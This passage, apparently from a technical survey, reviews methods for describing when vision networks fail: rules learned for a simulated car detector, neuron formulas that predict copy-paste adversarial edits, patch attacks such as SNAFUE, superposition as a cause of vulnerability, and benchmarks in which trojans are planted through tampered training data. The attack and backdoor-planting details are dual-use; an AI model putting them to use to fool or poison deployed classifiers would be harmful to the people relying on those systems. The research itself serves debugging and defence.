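| 2. One car partly hides another at a junction | 7:30 or later, any weather except "neutral", first car under 11.3 m away | 27.7% | 44.9% |
| 3. Three cars merge in front of a rising sun | "neutral" weather, 8:00 or earlier, first car's heading at most 218°, third car's red value at most 95 | 38.3% | 83.4% |
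| 4. One car cuts in while another crosses the centre line | a particular model for each of three cars, plus three colour ranges | 10.4% | 57.3% |

With 500 images, the later figures are uncertain by about three to four percentage points either way. Kim and colleagues chose the best of four rules for each scene after seeing these results, which makes the results look slightly better than they are. Both effects are far too small to explain increases of 17 to 52 points, so the rules do pick out scenes that are harder for this detector.

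### Reading the rules aloud

The camera in the first scene is at x = −209.09, so the condition on the x coordinate puts the other car within 8.33 m in that direction, which nearly repeats the condition on distance. In effect, the rule is that the detector fails, by missing the car or drawing an extra box, when a Pranger (one of the game's car models) is closer than about 9 m. This is useful to learn from 950 images, because most people would expect a nearby car to be easier to find. The best rule for correct detections is consistent with this. Its single condition is equivalent to a distance of more than 11 m, and it raises the success rate from 65.3% to 89.4%.

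The effect of the car model is less clear. Deleting the car model condition from the program and generating another 500 images would show whether the detector fails on all nearby cars or mainly on this model.

The second rule is easier to misread because it includes time and weather conditions that don't distinguish failures from correct detections. The best rule for *correct* detections in the same scene also requires 7:30 or later and any weather except "neutral". It differs in requiring the first car to be at least 11.3 m away and to belong to one of eight models. Time and weather were probably just earlier splits on the path down the decision tree, and distance is the only condition in the failure rule that separates it from the rule for correct detections.

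The third rule makes more sense. It picks out the early morning, and Kim and colleagues had chosen a place where the sun rises straight ahead of the camera, so glare could explain the failures. The fourth rule uses ordinary words but is otherwise hard to read. It specifies the model of each of three cars, a green value between 92.25 and 158 and a blue value of at most 84.25 for the first car, and a red value between 178 and 224 for the third. An engineer could check a scene against this list but would learn little from it about what is wrong with the detector.

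### How many of the failures the rules catch

Kim and colleagues report that recall was very low for the failure rules, and in some cases zero. The ranges in the programs show roughly how low. The recall of a rule is

recall = (share of scenes that match × precision) / overall failure rate.

If the program picks car models uniformly, one scene in 14 has a Pranger. Even if every Pranger were close enough to match, the first rule would cover at most (1/14 × 0.872) / 0.347 of the failures, or 18%. The third rule requires one of 14 kinds of weather, two of 12 hours and a red value in the lowest 37% of its range, so it matches fewer than one scene in 200 and its recall is below 1%. The fourth matches about one scene in 180,000, so its recall is around 0.003%.

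The fourth rule almost certainly matched only one of the 950 training scenes, presumably the one that the anchors method started from. It still generalises to some extent, since 57.3% of the new scenes built from it failed. But fixing everything it describes would have removed almost none of the detector's failures. The second rule is much broader but has much lower precision.

Kim and colleagues also report that the best failure rules cover 69% to 96% of the original feature space. These figures cannot be the share of scenes that match the rules, because the first rule accepts only one in 14 car models.

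This pattern arises because they ranked the rules by precision and used the number of matching scenes only to break ties. That ranking is reasonable if the goal is a reliable supply of failures to study, but for a list of the detector's weaknesses, recall should have counted too.

### Adding information from inside the network

Kim and colleagues tried to improve the rules with activation patterns, which record whether each neuron in a layer is on or off. They found the pattern that best matched the failures and relabelled the failed images according to whether they showed it. They hoped that images with the pattern would have more in common and so be easier to describe. The table gives the failure rates on 500 new images.

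| Rule learner | Scene 1 | Scene 2 | Scene 3 | Scene 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule (original program) | 34.7% | 27.7% | 38.3% | 10.4% |
| Decision tree | 70.3% | 41.8% | 50.6% | 37.5% |
| Decision tree with patterns | 73.0% | 44.9% | 49.4% | 9.9% |
| Anchors | 87.2% | 35.7% | 83.4% | 57.3% |
| Anchors with patterns | 67.4% | 42.2% | 36.5% | 17.6% |

The patterns made the failure rules worse in five of eight comparisons. In two of those, the detector failed slightly less often on scenes from the failure rules than on scenes from the original program. But the patterns raised the precision of rules about correct detections in six of eight comparisons.

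Kim and colleagues blame weak patterns for the unreliable results on failures. Their measure of how well a pattern fits its label averaged 65% for correct images but never exceeded 27.6% for failures. The fourth scene had about 99 failures among its 950 training images. If the measure is the share of failures that show the pattern, only about 21 of them showed it, and few methods would learn a good rule from so few examples. The failures may also have had several unrelated causes, in which case no single pattern would fit most of them. On this evidence, looking inside the network helps describe where it works but doesn't reliably help describe where it fails.

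### What the simulator leaves out

A rule can mention only features that the simulator exposes. In the second scene, GTA-V sometimes put pedestrians near the camera although the program specified none, and the detector often mistook them for cars. Users can't control these pedestrians or get data about them from the game, so no rule could include the condition "a pedestrian is nearby". Kim and colleagues suspect that this is why anchors did badly in this scene.

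They planned to move to CARLA, a simulator made for driving research, to get repeatable scenes, but that may not be enough. *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* tried five driving set-ups on two open-source simulators and found that inconsistent results were common and could significantly affect the tests.

The vocabulary also changes from one simulator to the next. *David vs. Goliath* (2025), which compares language models that write Scenic scripts for CARLA, notes that the available weather presets and object types differ between simulators. Kim and colleagues' rules are even more specific to their setting, because they fixed the camera's position and direction in each program. A condition such as "x coordinate at most −200.76" cannot be reused even one street away.

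A single "incorrect" label also groups different kinds of failure together. In *ScenicRules* (2026), a driving benchmark built on Scenic, the same program led to a collision in one run and a swerve out of the lane in another. A rule learned from both kinds of run may not describe either of them well.

Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, used real driving data to learn readable rules about when a detector makes mistakes. One of their typical cases of reliable detection is a clear day on a city street with an image contrast of 0.67. Different features are available without a simulator. Here, weather and street type come from annotations, and contrast comes from the image itself. The rules apply to real photographs, which Kim and colleagues' rules may not. However, researchers can't generate more real photographs to match a rule, as they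 can with simulated images.

In *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events*, Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2022) started from real images that networks for in-car sensing had got wrong, for example by misjudging which way a driver's head was turned. They grouped the images by which neurons had mattered most to the output, then used a genetic algorithm to find simulator settings that produced similar images. A rule learner turned the settings into conditions, such as a head turned by more than 60 degrees with the light at an angle above 45 degrees. The networks' accuracy dropped by up to 80% in the regions the rules described.

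After generating failures, their method searches for images that are as similar as possible to those failures but that the network gets right. If both groups contain drivers with blue eyes, the method drops eye colour from the rule. Kim and colleagues' second rule could have benefited from this step.

### Richer languages and better scores

Recent studies have searched languages that can express more than a list of thresholds. Collevati, Eiter and Higuera, in *Leveraging Neurosymbolic AI for Slice Discovery*, used inductive logic programming, a form of program synthesis that learns logical rules from positive and negative examples. They trained the detector YOLOv5 on computer-drawn scenes in which a few kinds of vehicle were extremely rare, about one vehicle in 2,000 for each kind. The detector then confused those vehicles with similar ones, so Collevati and colleagues knew in advance what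 a good rule should mention. One of the rules they recovered was

`hard(V0) :- contains(V0,V1), south(V1), utility(V1).`

In words, a scene is hard if it contains a utility bike that faces south. The rule applies to any bike in the scene, whereas Kim and colleagues' rules have to refer to "the first car" or "the third car".

Collevati and colleagues tested three rule-learning systems on nine classes that each contained a rare vehicle. With all the data, FOLD-R++ found the right vehicle in all nine classes and Popper in six. FastLAS found five and ran out of time on three, although at its best setting it had found all nine from half the data. This is good evidence that the search works when a short description exists in the vocabulary. But the rules often added a direction that they had not made rare. Perhaps the bikes were harder to detect from the front and back, or perhaps the systems picked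 up a coincidence.

*Automated Test Validators for Flaky Cyber-Physical System Simulators* (Jodat, Gaaloul and colleagues, 2025) has the strongest recent results. It used genetic programming, which breeds programs by recombining and mutating the best ones so far. The grammar allows arithmetic conditions joined by "and" and "or", so it could produce `distance - 2 * speed < 0`, a rule against following another car by less than two seconds. A decision tree that tests one feature at a time would need many thresholds to approximate this rule.

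They tried three scores for guiding the search, and the best was the Ochiai formula, which programmers use to rank the lines of a faulty program by suspicion. For a rule that matches f failures and s successes, out of F failures in all, it is

f / √(F × (f + s)).

This equals the square root of precision times recall, so a rule scores well only if both are reasonably high. In the invented road scenes from earlier, "night" scores 0.40. Adding "distance under 9 m" raises the score to 0.57, and adding rain as well lowers it to 0.42. Kim and colleagues' fourth rule would score about 0.004.

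Jodat and colleagues kept only rules with a precision above 90% on the training data. On average, sets of these rules correctly predicted 89% of outcomes in tests from aerospace, networking and autonomous driving. A test that no rule matched counted as an error. Rules from the Ochiai search were significantly more accurate than decision trees and ordinary rule learners. When repeated simulations of the same inputs gave different results, accuracy varied by only about 4%. This suggests that random noise has little effect on accuracy, but it is weaker evidence about GTA-V's pedestrians, which may repeatedly cause the same error without being among the features.

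They also asked people to compare the rules with technical standards and published findings. On average, 80% of the rules agreed with these documents and 8.7% agreed in part. The rest described conditions that the documents didn't cover but the evaluators found plausible, and none contradicted them. This is more human checking than Kim and colleagues did, but it didn't test whether readers could use a rule to predict a failure.

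Many of these rules describe the task more than the system. A car that travels at over 90 km/h at night in heavy traffic is likely to crash whatever network drives it. Jodat and colleagues wanted such rules because they aimed to skip tests whose outcome was already predictable. Someone looking for the faults of a particular network has to filter them out, and can do so by comparing two systems on the same scenes, since a scene in which both fail equally shows no difference. Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach*, searched CARLA for scenes in which two versions of a driving system behaved differently, then learned rules for where the difference occurred.

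### Scenes that are close to failing

Rules about scenes cannot distinguish an image from its adversarial copy, but they could still predict which scenes are easy to attack. The learning procedure works with any label, so an engineer could replace the label "the detector was wrong" with "an attack using a very small perturbation succeeded".

*Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes a roughly similar experiment on whole driving systems. It takes simulated drives that went well and uses fuzzing, which tries many variations of a test, to find which drives can be made to fail. A random forest then predicts the outcome from three features of the original drive: the shortest time to a collision, the distance to the other vehicle and the relative speed. Its recall was between 0.64 and 0.86 in all scenarios but one, where it was 0.31. Precision was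 only 0.12 to 0.41, so most of its warnings were false alarms. This is the opposite of Kim and colleagues' result. A random forest is also much harder to read than a rule.

For image detectors, the main obstacle is the number of queries needed to label the training images. Kim and colleagues ran the detector once on each of their 950 training images. If a black-box attack takes 1,000 queries per image, labeling the same set with it would take 950,000 queries.

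## Image-editing experiments: attacks predicted from descriptions of single neurons

Another line of research looks inside the network, which rules about distance or weather do not. It describes what single neurons respond to, then uses the descriptions to predict which edits to an image will change the network's answer. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) searched for a logical formula to describe each neuron. They treated this as program synthesis, in which the formula is the program and the neuron's behaviour on a set of images supplies the examples. The formula describes a neuron, not a failure, so someone still has to work out what could go wrong.

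### From labelled pixels to a formula

Mu and Andreas studied a ResNet-18 that classifies photographs of scenes, such as corridors and swimming holes. They examined the 512 neurons of its last convolutional layer, just before the class scores. Given an image, each neuron produces a coarse grid of activations, one for each region of the image. They enlarged this grid to the size of the image and marked the pixels where the activation was in the neuron's top 0.5% across all images. These pixels form the neuron's mask.

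The vocabulary came from ADE20k, a collection of scene photographs with labels for individual pixels. It has 1,105 concepts, including scenes, objects, parts of objects and colours, and each concept also has a mask. An earlier method, NetDissect, described a neuron by the one concept whose mask overlapped most with the neuron's. The measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU). For a neuron with mask N and a description with mask L,

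IoU = |N ∩ L| / |N ∪ L|,

which is the number of pixels in both masks divided by the number in at least one.

Mu and Andreas replaced the single concept with a formula that joins concepts by AND, OR and NOT. Their formula for unit 483 is "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". The pixel counts below are invented to illustrate how a search could find this formula. The neuron's mask has 1,000 pixels.

| Formula | Pixels matched | Of these, in the neuron's mask | IoU |
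|---|---|---|---|
| river | 800 | 130 | 0.078 |
| water | 3,000 | 300 | 0.081 |
| water OR river | 3,800 | 430 | 0.098 |
| water AND NOT blue | 1,300 | 280 | 0.139 |
| (water AND NOT blue) OR river | 2,100 | 410 | 0.152 |
| (water OR river) AND NOT blue | 1,800 | 400 | 0.167 |

The last formula matches 1,800 pixels, and the neuron is strongly active on 400 of them. In the terms used for failure rules, the formula has 22% precision and 40% recall. IoU is high only if precision and recall are both high.

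With 1,105 concepts and three connectives (AND, OR, AND NOT), there are about 12 billion formulas of up to three concepts, according to *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025). That is too many to try, so Mu and Andreas used beam search. It scores each concept on its own and keeps the ten best. It then extends each of these with every other concept, keeps the ten best results, and repeats this step until the formulas reach the maximum length. With a maximum of three concepts, it scores roughly 67,000 formulas.

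The example shows why it helps to keep ten formulas at each step. A search that kept only the best one would go from "water" to "water AND NOT blue" and end with "(water AND NOT blue) OR river", which scores 0.152. It would miss the better formula, which extends "water OR river", because "water OR river" scores lower than "water AND NOT blue" and would be dropped.

La Rosa and Gilpin built a search that always finds the best formula of the permitted form. For each partial formula, it calculates an upper limit on the score that any extension could reach, and it drops the formula if that limit is below the best score so far. When concepts overlapped, as water and blue do, 10% to 40% of the formulas from beam search were not the best.

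### What longer formulas add

Allowing up to ten concepts instead of one raised the mean IoU from 0.059 to 0.099. For some neurons, the extra concepts corrected a misleading label. The best single concept for unit 106 is "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The IoU rises to 0.12 with three concepts and 0.17 with ten, and the ten-concept formula lists baseball fields, tennis courts and other sports grounds but excludes football fields. Longer formulas also made more of the labels unique. The share rose from 42% with one concept, when 15 neurons were labelled "pool table", to 97% with three.

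The later concepts often add little, though. Three concepts describe unit 0 ("reception OR work surface OR bar") with an IoU of 0.106, and seven more raise the IoU only to 0.107. A penalty on length would have stopped this search at three concepts.

Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged that 31% responded to at least some unrelated things, such as bookcases and fire stations. Of the other 88, 28 had formulas that made sense only alongside the images. For example, the neuron with the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" detected vertical rails, for which the dataset has no label.

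Later work has tried to relax two of the method's restrictions, its reliance on hand-labelled pixels and its 0.5% threshold. Because labelling by hand is expensive, *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) takes the masks from image-segmentation models that accept any list of concepts. For one range of activations, the formulas scored between 0.107 and 0.165 depending on the model, compared with 0.152 for human labels. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) points out that the original formulas cover only a neuron's highest activations, and groups activations into ranges to describe more of them. The wider coverage matters because an attack may work by changing many neurons' activations slightly without bringing any neuron into its top 0.5%.

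### From a formula to an edited image

The neurons in this layer feed directly into the class scores, so the weight between a neuron and a class indicates how much the neuron's activation raises that class's score. Mu and Andreas looked at the neurons with the largest weights for a class and picked out formulas that seemed out of place.

The neuron for non-blue water contributes strongly to "swimming hole", which suggests that colouring the water blue should turn the neuron off. Doing this to a photograph of a swimming hole changed the answer to "grotto". Another neuron contributes to "clean room" (a laboratory free of dust) but also responds to ice and igloos. Pasting an igloo into a photograph of a corridor changed the answer from "corridor" to "clean room", although the photograph still showed a corridor. The researchers called such visible edits "copy-paste" adversarial examples, to distinguish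 them from changes that people can't see.

Mu and Andreas also tried the edited images on three networks they hadn't examined. The blue water misled many of the networks, so the association probably comes from their shared training photographs. The igloo did not work across networks, so Mu and Andreas attributed its effect to a quirk of this ResNet-18.

Mu and Andreas made the edits by hand and gave no success rate over a large set of photographs, so the edits show that such attacks exist but not how often they work. When they varied the size and position of the pasted object, the igloo was fairly reliable, but a cradle meant to change the prediction from "street" to "fire escape" was less reliable. Objects that were too small had no effect.

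### The same method on sentences

Mu and Andreas repeated the experiment on natural language inference. The network takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). The concepts were the 2,000 most common words, the parts of speech, and the amount of overlap between the two sentences. They also added an operator, NEIGHBORS, for the five words closest in meaning to a given word.

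Many neurons respond to single words. Unit 39 responds to "nobody" in the hypothesis and makes the network more likely to answer "contradiction". In one example, the premise describes three women preparing a meal, and the network correctly classified the hypothesis "The ladies are cooking" as entailed. Mu and Andreas changed the hypothesis to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking". The correct answer is now "neutral", since the premise doesn't rule out other cooks, but the network answered "contradiction".

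This differs from an adversarial example as defined earlier, because the correct answer changes along with the sentence. In two of Mu and Andreas's four printed examples, the network's answer does not change. In one of these, the premise describes people sitting in a station, and the hypothesis says they are inside. After Mu and Andreas replaced the station with a pool, the hypothesis no longer followed, but the network still answered "entailment". The neuron they targeted responds to "inside" in the hypothesis, regardless of the premise.

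The vision network tended to be more accurate on inputs that activated neurons whose formulas fit them well (a correlation of 0.31). The language network was less accurate on such inputs (−0.60), presumably because a neuron that a few words can explain is too crude for the task. An engineer looking for weaknesses could therefore start with the neurons that have the highest IoU in the language network, but not in the vision network.

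More recently, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) automated the step from description to attack in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*. CLIP represents images and text in the same space, and they studied a version that processes images with a transformer. They approximated each neuron's effect on the output as a weighted sum of a few text descriptions. One neuron's list includes a stretch limousine, a pinstriped suit and the neck folds of a bullmastiff. If a neuron responds to both ships and cars, things associated with ships may lead CLIP to misclassify an image as a car. They used such overlaps to generate misleading images in bulk. The lists have no AND or NOT, so they convey less about exceptions than Mu and Andreas's formulas do.

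### Readable attacks without a program search

Other researchers start from an attack and look for a description afterwards. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, used BigGAN, a network that generates realistic images, to make patches that they inserted into photographs. An attack that adjusts pixels directly tends to produce something like textured noise. They adjusted the values inside the generator instead, so that the result would contain shapes and objects a person can name. For a change δ to those values, they minimised

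E[ L(F(A(x, δ, t, l)), y) + R(A(x, δ, t, l)) ].

A inserts the patch into photograph x at location l and applies a distortion t, such as a change of size. F gives the class scores, and L is small when they favour the target class y. R penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. The average is over many photographs, locations and distortions, so the patch has to work on nearly any photograph of the source class. Optional terms in R "disguise" the patch by making it look realistic and unlike the target class.

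The patches also worked when printed. Casper and colleagues printed the ten best of 100 and photographed each beside nine objects that the network otherwise classified correctly, including a banana and a toaster. The network's mean confidence in the target class was 31%, with a standard deviation of 32 points, so the effect varied widely between combinations. For comparison, resized photographs of the target class, used as patches on ordinary digital images, produced a mean confidence of 0.24%.

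A person has to look at a patch to turn it into a description. Patches that made a ResNet-50 classify bees as flies contained coloured balls, which reminded the researchers of traffic lights. When they pasted a traffic light into a photograph of a bee, the network's classification changed from bee with 55% confidence to fly with 97% confidence.

Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, removed the person from the search. Their method, SNAFUE, looks for natural images that have the same effect on the network as synthetic patches:

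1. Make 30 synthetic patches for a source class and a target class, and keep the ten best.
2. Record the activations that each patch produces in the network's last hidden layer.
3. Compare these with the activations for 265,457 natural images, and keep the 300 most similar. Leave out any image for which the target class is among the network's ten most likely answers.
4. Paste each of the 300 into 50 photographs of the source class, and keep the ten that raise the target's score most.

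A test of SNAFUE on an ImageNet ResNet-18 used each of the 1,000 classes as the source and the five classes that the network most confused with it as targets. Of the 50,000 natural patches, 6.9% succeeded on at least half of the photographs, compared with 10.4% of patches cut from the centre of photographs of the target class. A patch showing something else was therefore about two-thirds as likely to succeed as one showing the target. Some of the mistakes are easy to describe. For example, a patch showing a cat can make the network classify an envelope as a carton, and one showing a young child can make it classify a tandem bicycle as a tricycle.

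| | Compositional explanations | Feature-level adversaries | SNAFUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it searches | Formulas over labelled concepts | Values inside an image generator | Natural images |
| Access to the network | Activations and final weights | Full access, including gradients | The same, including activations |
| Other requirements | Images with labelled pixels | An image generator | A generator and many unlabelled images |
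| Output | One formula per neuron | Synthetic patches for a chosen pair of classes | Ten natural patches for a chosen pair of classes |
| What a person does | Picks a suspicious formula and makes the edit | Names the pattern and finds a natural example | Names what the ten patches share |

None of these methods is a black-box attack like OPPSLA, although the 2021 patches could transfer from a group of networks to one the attacker had not used. Only compositional explanations produce a description in words, but the other two methods make it easier to choose a class to attack. SNAFUE leaves a person with a small but not trivial job, which Casper and colleagues tried to automate by captioning each patch and asking ChatGPT what the captions had in common. This worked for cats and children, but it gave only "birds" for a set of black-and-white birds and no common theme for a set of striped objects.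 The experiment used 2022 models, so it is a poor guide to what current ones can do.

### What a successful edit confirms

In their 2021 study, Casper and colleagues argue that adversarial examples are useful for understanding a network as well as for attacking it. They reason that if a feature fools a network, the network associates that feature with the wrong class, at least in that context. Explanations of such an association need testing because plausible ones are easy to make up. A synthetic patch is a poor test because it may work through a pattern that people don't notice. A photograph of a real traffic light is unlikely to contain the same pattern. If adding the photograph to images of bees also makes the network classify them as flies, someone has understood the mistake well enough to exploit it.

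Testing an explanation by the edits it predicts is a better standard than plausibility and can prove the explanation wrong, but an edit can also succeed for unrelated reasons. The igloo may have worked because it is white, or because it hid the part of the photograph that looked most like a corridor. Similarly, the SNAFUE patches that made one brown dog breed look like another contained brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass, and Casper and colleagues could not tell which of these mattered.

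Selection further weakens the evidence. For most of the attacks in the 2021 study, the researchers chose from up to ten natural patches and show the six photographs out of 50 on which the chosen patch worked best. These examples prove that the network can make the mistake, but a general claim such as "traffic lights make bees look like flies" needs the average over all 50 photographs. SNAFUE's success rates are more informative because they include the failures.

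SNAFUE's results also suggest that hidden patterns are a problem when the classes are unrelated. Casper and colleagues tried to get a network to mistake ten kinds of clothing for ten traffic-related objects, such as fire engines. The synthetic patches usually succeeded on more than half of the photographs, but only one of the 1,000 natural patches did. The search may have missed better natural patches, but if the synthetic ones had worked because of the objects that people saw in them, natural images of similar things should have succeeded more often.

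There is a more direct check for an edit based on a neuron's formula. ResNet-18 averages each neuron's activations over the image, and a class's raw score is a weighted sum of the 512 averages plus a constant, so one can calculate how much of a change in score passed through any one neuron. Suppose the igloo raises the score of "clean room" by 6 relative to "corridor". If the igloo neuron's average activation rises by 2, and its weight for "clean room" is 0.5 higher than its weight for "corridor", the neuron accounts for 1 of the 6. The edit would have worked as predicted, but mostly because of other neurons. Pasting in other white objects of the same size would show whether the igloo itself mattered.

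Mu and Andreas warn against treating their formulas as causal proof that a network encodes a concept. A survey, *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), criticizes them for not validating how well grounded the explanations are. The image edits partly address that criticism. Addressing it more fully requires a network whose weakness is known beforehand. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) scores several methods, including SNAFUE, on deliberately planted flaws.

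### Features that share neurons

A formula for one neuron can be accurate and still predict the wrong attack. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, which they first posted in October 2025. A network usually has to represent more features than it has neurons. It can do this by giving each feature a direction, which is a pattern of activity across several neurons, and letting the directions overlap. This is known as superposition. If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, then the network's reading of feature j is

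aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over all i ≠ j.

The sum is interference from the other features. It is small on ordinary images because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many features slightly so that their effects add up.

Suppose a layer has two neurons for three classes. Class 1 has the direction (1, 0), class 2 has (0, 1) and class 3 has (0.71, 0.71). A formula search would correctly describe the second neuron as "class 2 OR class 3". This description suggests that adding something typical of class 3 to an image of class 1 would move the network towards class 2. That copy-paste attack fails because the addition raises both neurons equally, so class 2 gains nothing on class 1. The formula can't predict this because it describes only the second neuron, and the outcome also depends on the first. If the direction of class 3 were (0.71, −0.71) instead, the same addition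 would push the network away from class 2, and removing traces of class 3 would push it towards class 2. Stevinson and colleagues use these two arrangements to show that networks with equally many neurons and classes can need quite different attacks.

They derived the most efficient small change for moving an input from class j to class k in a simple linear network. It is proportional to Wᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ), where W is the matrix that turns inputs into neuron activations, and wⱼ and wₖ are the directions the network uses to read off the two classes. The formula involves every neuron in the layer. In small trained networks, a standard attack that did not use this formula found nearly the same changes, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means an identical direction. When the layer had as many neurons as classes, 1,000 attacks produced no adversarial examples. The theory may also explain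 why attacks transfer between networks. Attacks carried over to another network 98% of the time when the training data forced both networks into the same arrangement of directions, and 5% of the time when it did not.

The evidence from image classifiers is less clear. Stevinson and colleagues trained transformers on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and varied the number of neurons in the layer just before the class scores. The correlation in the table measures how well interference in that layer predicts which other classes an attack disturbs.

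| Neurons in the layer | Correlation | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

With two neurons, the theory predicts the shape of the attacks very well. An attack that turned a truck into a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as expected from the overlaps. With ten neurons, there is little interference left in this layer and the correlation nearly disappears, but the network is almost as easy to fool. Interference among the class directions therefore can't be the main reason this transformer is vulnerable, although features in earlier layers may still interfere. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

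Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, take seriously the stronger view that superposition is the primary cause of adversarial examples. In small networks that represent 100 features with 20 neurons, they found that more superposition made the networks more vulnerable, and that training on adversarial examples reduced superposition. In a full-sized ResNet18, they could test only the second effect, and only indirectly. They used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that reconstruct a layer's activations from a long list of learned features, only a few of which are active at a time. The reconstructions were more accurate for adversarially trained networks, as expected if those networks had less superposition.

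If interference matters even in part, formulas that describe single neurons will reveal some weaknesses better than others. Pasting in an igloo is a large change that can strongly activate one neuron, and a formula may well predict its effect. An invisible change to every pixel can shift hundreds of neurons slightly, and no single formula would reveal that weakness. Mu and Andreas acknowledge that their method can't detect concepts that are spread over several neurons.

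A search could instead build its formulas from the features that a sparse autoencoder finds. In a preliminary experiment on a CLIP model, Stevinson and colleagues replaced one layer's 768 activations with a version rebuilt from a list of 49,152 features. Between 89% and 99% of the adversarial images still fooled the model, depending on the layer, so the features retain most of what makes the attacks work. Someone would still have to name the features, with the same risk of mistakes as when naming neurons.

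## Planted-flaw tests: comparing how well interpretable attacks reveal a known weakness

Explanations of an ordinary network's mistakes are hard to check because nobody knows the correct answer. In a planted-flaw test, researchers build a known weakness into a network, run a method on it, and show the output to people who don't know what the weakness is. The method's score is the share of people who can name the weakness. Sometimes researchers use a language model instead of people, which is cheaper.

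### Twelve trojans and a thousand people

The best-known test of this kind appears in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023). Researchers planted twelve trojans, four of each of three kinds, in a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. A trojan is a flaw that makes a network give a particular wrong answer when a trigger appears in the image. They planted the trojans by training the network for two more passes through tampered data, which lowered its accuracy on clean images by 2.9 percentage points.

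| Kind | Trigger | Tampering | How often the trigger works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A small picture, such as a clownfish, pasted anywhere | 1 image in 3,000 | 92% to 98% |
| Style | The whole image redrawn in a texture, such as wood grain | 1 image in 3,000 | 82% to 100% |
| Natural feature | An object already in the photograph, such as a fork | About 1 image in 1,500, with only the label changed | 31% to 43% |

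Half of the patch and style trojans work on only one class of image each. For example, a strawberry makes the network classify a red wolf as a goose, but should have no such effect on other animals. A rule would need an "and" to describe this flaw fully, because the image must contain both a red wolf and a strawberry.

The researchers compared nine methods. Four were versions of feature visualisation, which generates an image that strongly excites a chosen neuron. A fifth, TABOR, tries to reconstruct a trojan's trigger directly. The other four were attacks: ordinary adversarial patches, two kinds of feature-level patch made with an image generator, and SNAFUE, which looks for natural images to paste in. The researchers supplied information that an engineer examining an ordinary network would not have. For every method, they specified which wrong class the trojan produced, and for the attacks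 they also specified the class of image it worked on, if there was only one.

A thousand people took part, 100 for each method and 100 who saw the output of all nine. For each trojan, they looked at a method's ten best images and chose the trigger from eight options, which the researchers had picked to be moderately confusing. Random guessing would score 12.5%.

The feature-level patches and SNAFUE were among the best methods, but none of the nine helped people find the trigger more than half the time, and the top score was 49%. If everyone who didn't recognise the trigger guessed at random among the eight options, only about 42% recognised it, since 0.42 + 0.58/8 ≈ 0.49. Showing people the output of all nine methods worked best, though not by a statistically significant margin.

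None of the methods revealed the style trojans. Some scores on these were above chance, but the researchers suspect this was due to the multiple-choice format. TABOR's images looked like noise, and the noise may have resembled the right option more than the wrong ones.

SNAFUE can also miss a flaw even when the trigger itself is among the images it searches. When the researchers added the four patch triggers to its collection of natural images, it ranked the right one in its top ten only twice.

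They also tried 16 saliency methods, which highlight the parts of an image that influence the network's answer. These had an easier task, because the images already contained the trigger and the methods only had to highlight it. Only one method, which covers up parts of the image and measures how the score changes, consistently did better than a simple edge detector.

### What the 2024 competition changed

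The benchmark became a public contest, which Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) describe in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*. One challenge was to beat the 49% record, which Jieun Yun's team did by improving one of the feature-level patch methods. Together, the methods tested by then had helped people find all the patch and natural-feature trojans, but the style trojans remained hard to find.

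The other challenge was to identify four secret triggers using any method. Participants had no options to choose from, so this was closer to real debugging. Five entries included guesses.

| Secret trigger | Wrong class | How often the trigger works | Entries that named it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoon | Lawn mower | 24.2% | 5 of 5 |
| Carrot | Drum | 32.2% | 3 of 5 |
| Chair | Coho salmon | 17.6% | 4 of 5 |
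| Potted plant | Punching bag | 40.0% | 3 of 5 |

The entry that used SNAFUE named only the spoon. It guessed "boxing gloves" for the punching bag. The network probably learned that association from ordinary photographs, but it was not the planted one.

Yun's and Angus Nicolson's entries both named all four triggers. Nicolson's method, TextCAVs, produces words instead of pictures. For each concept in a long list, it estimates how strongly the concept pushes the network towards the wrong class, then ranks the concepts by how much stronger that push is than in a clean ImageNet network. Yun's team also compared the trojaned network with a clean one. This comparison works very well for finding trojans, but it would not work for a natural flaw, because a clean network trained on the same photographs would probably have the flaw too.

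### Agents that write test programs

More recent work gives the whole investigation to a language model. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, built an agent called SAIA that looks for features an image classifier depends on but shouldn't. It works as follows:

1. The agent receives a classifier for one concept, such as "bench", and can retrieve the real photographs that score highest.
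2. It lists hypotheses about what raises or lowers the score.
3. It writes a short Python program to test them, and runs it.
4. It reads the scores, revises its list and writes more tests until it reaches a conclusion, which it states in words.
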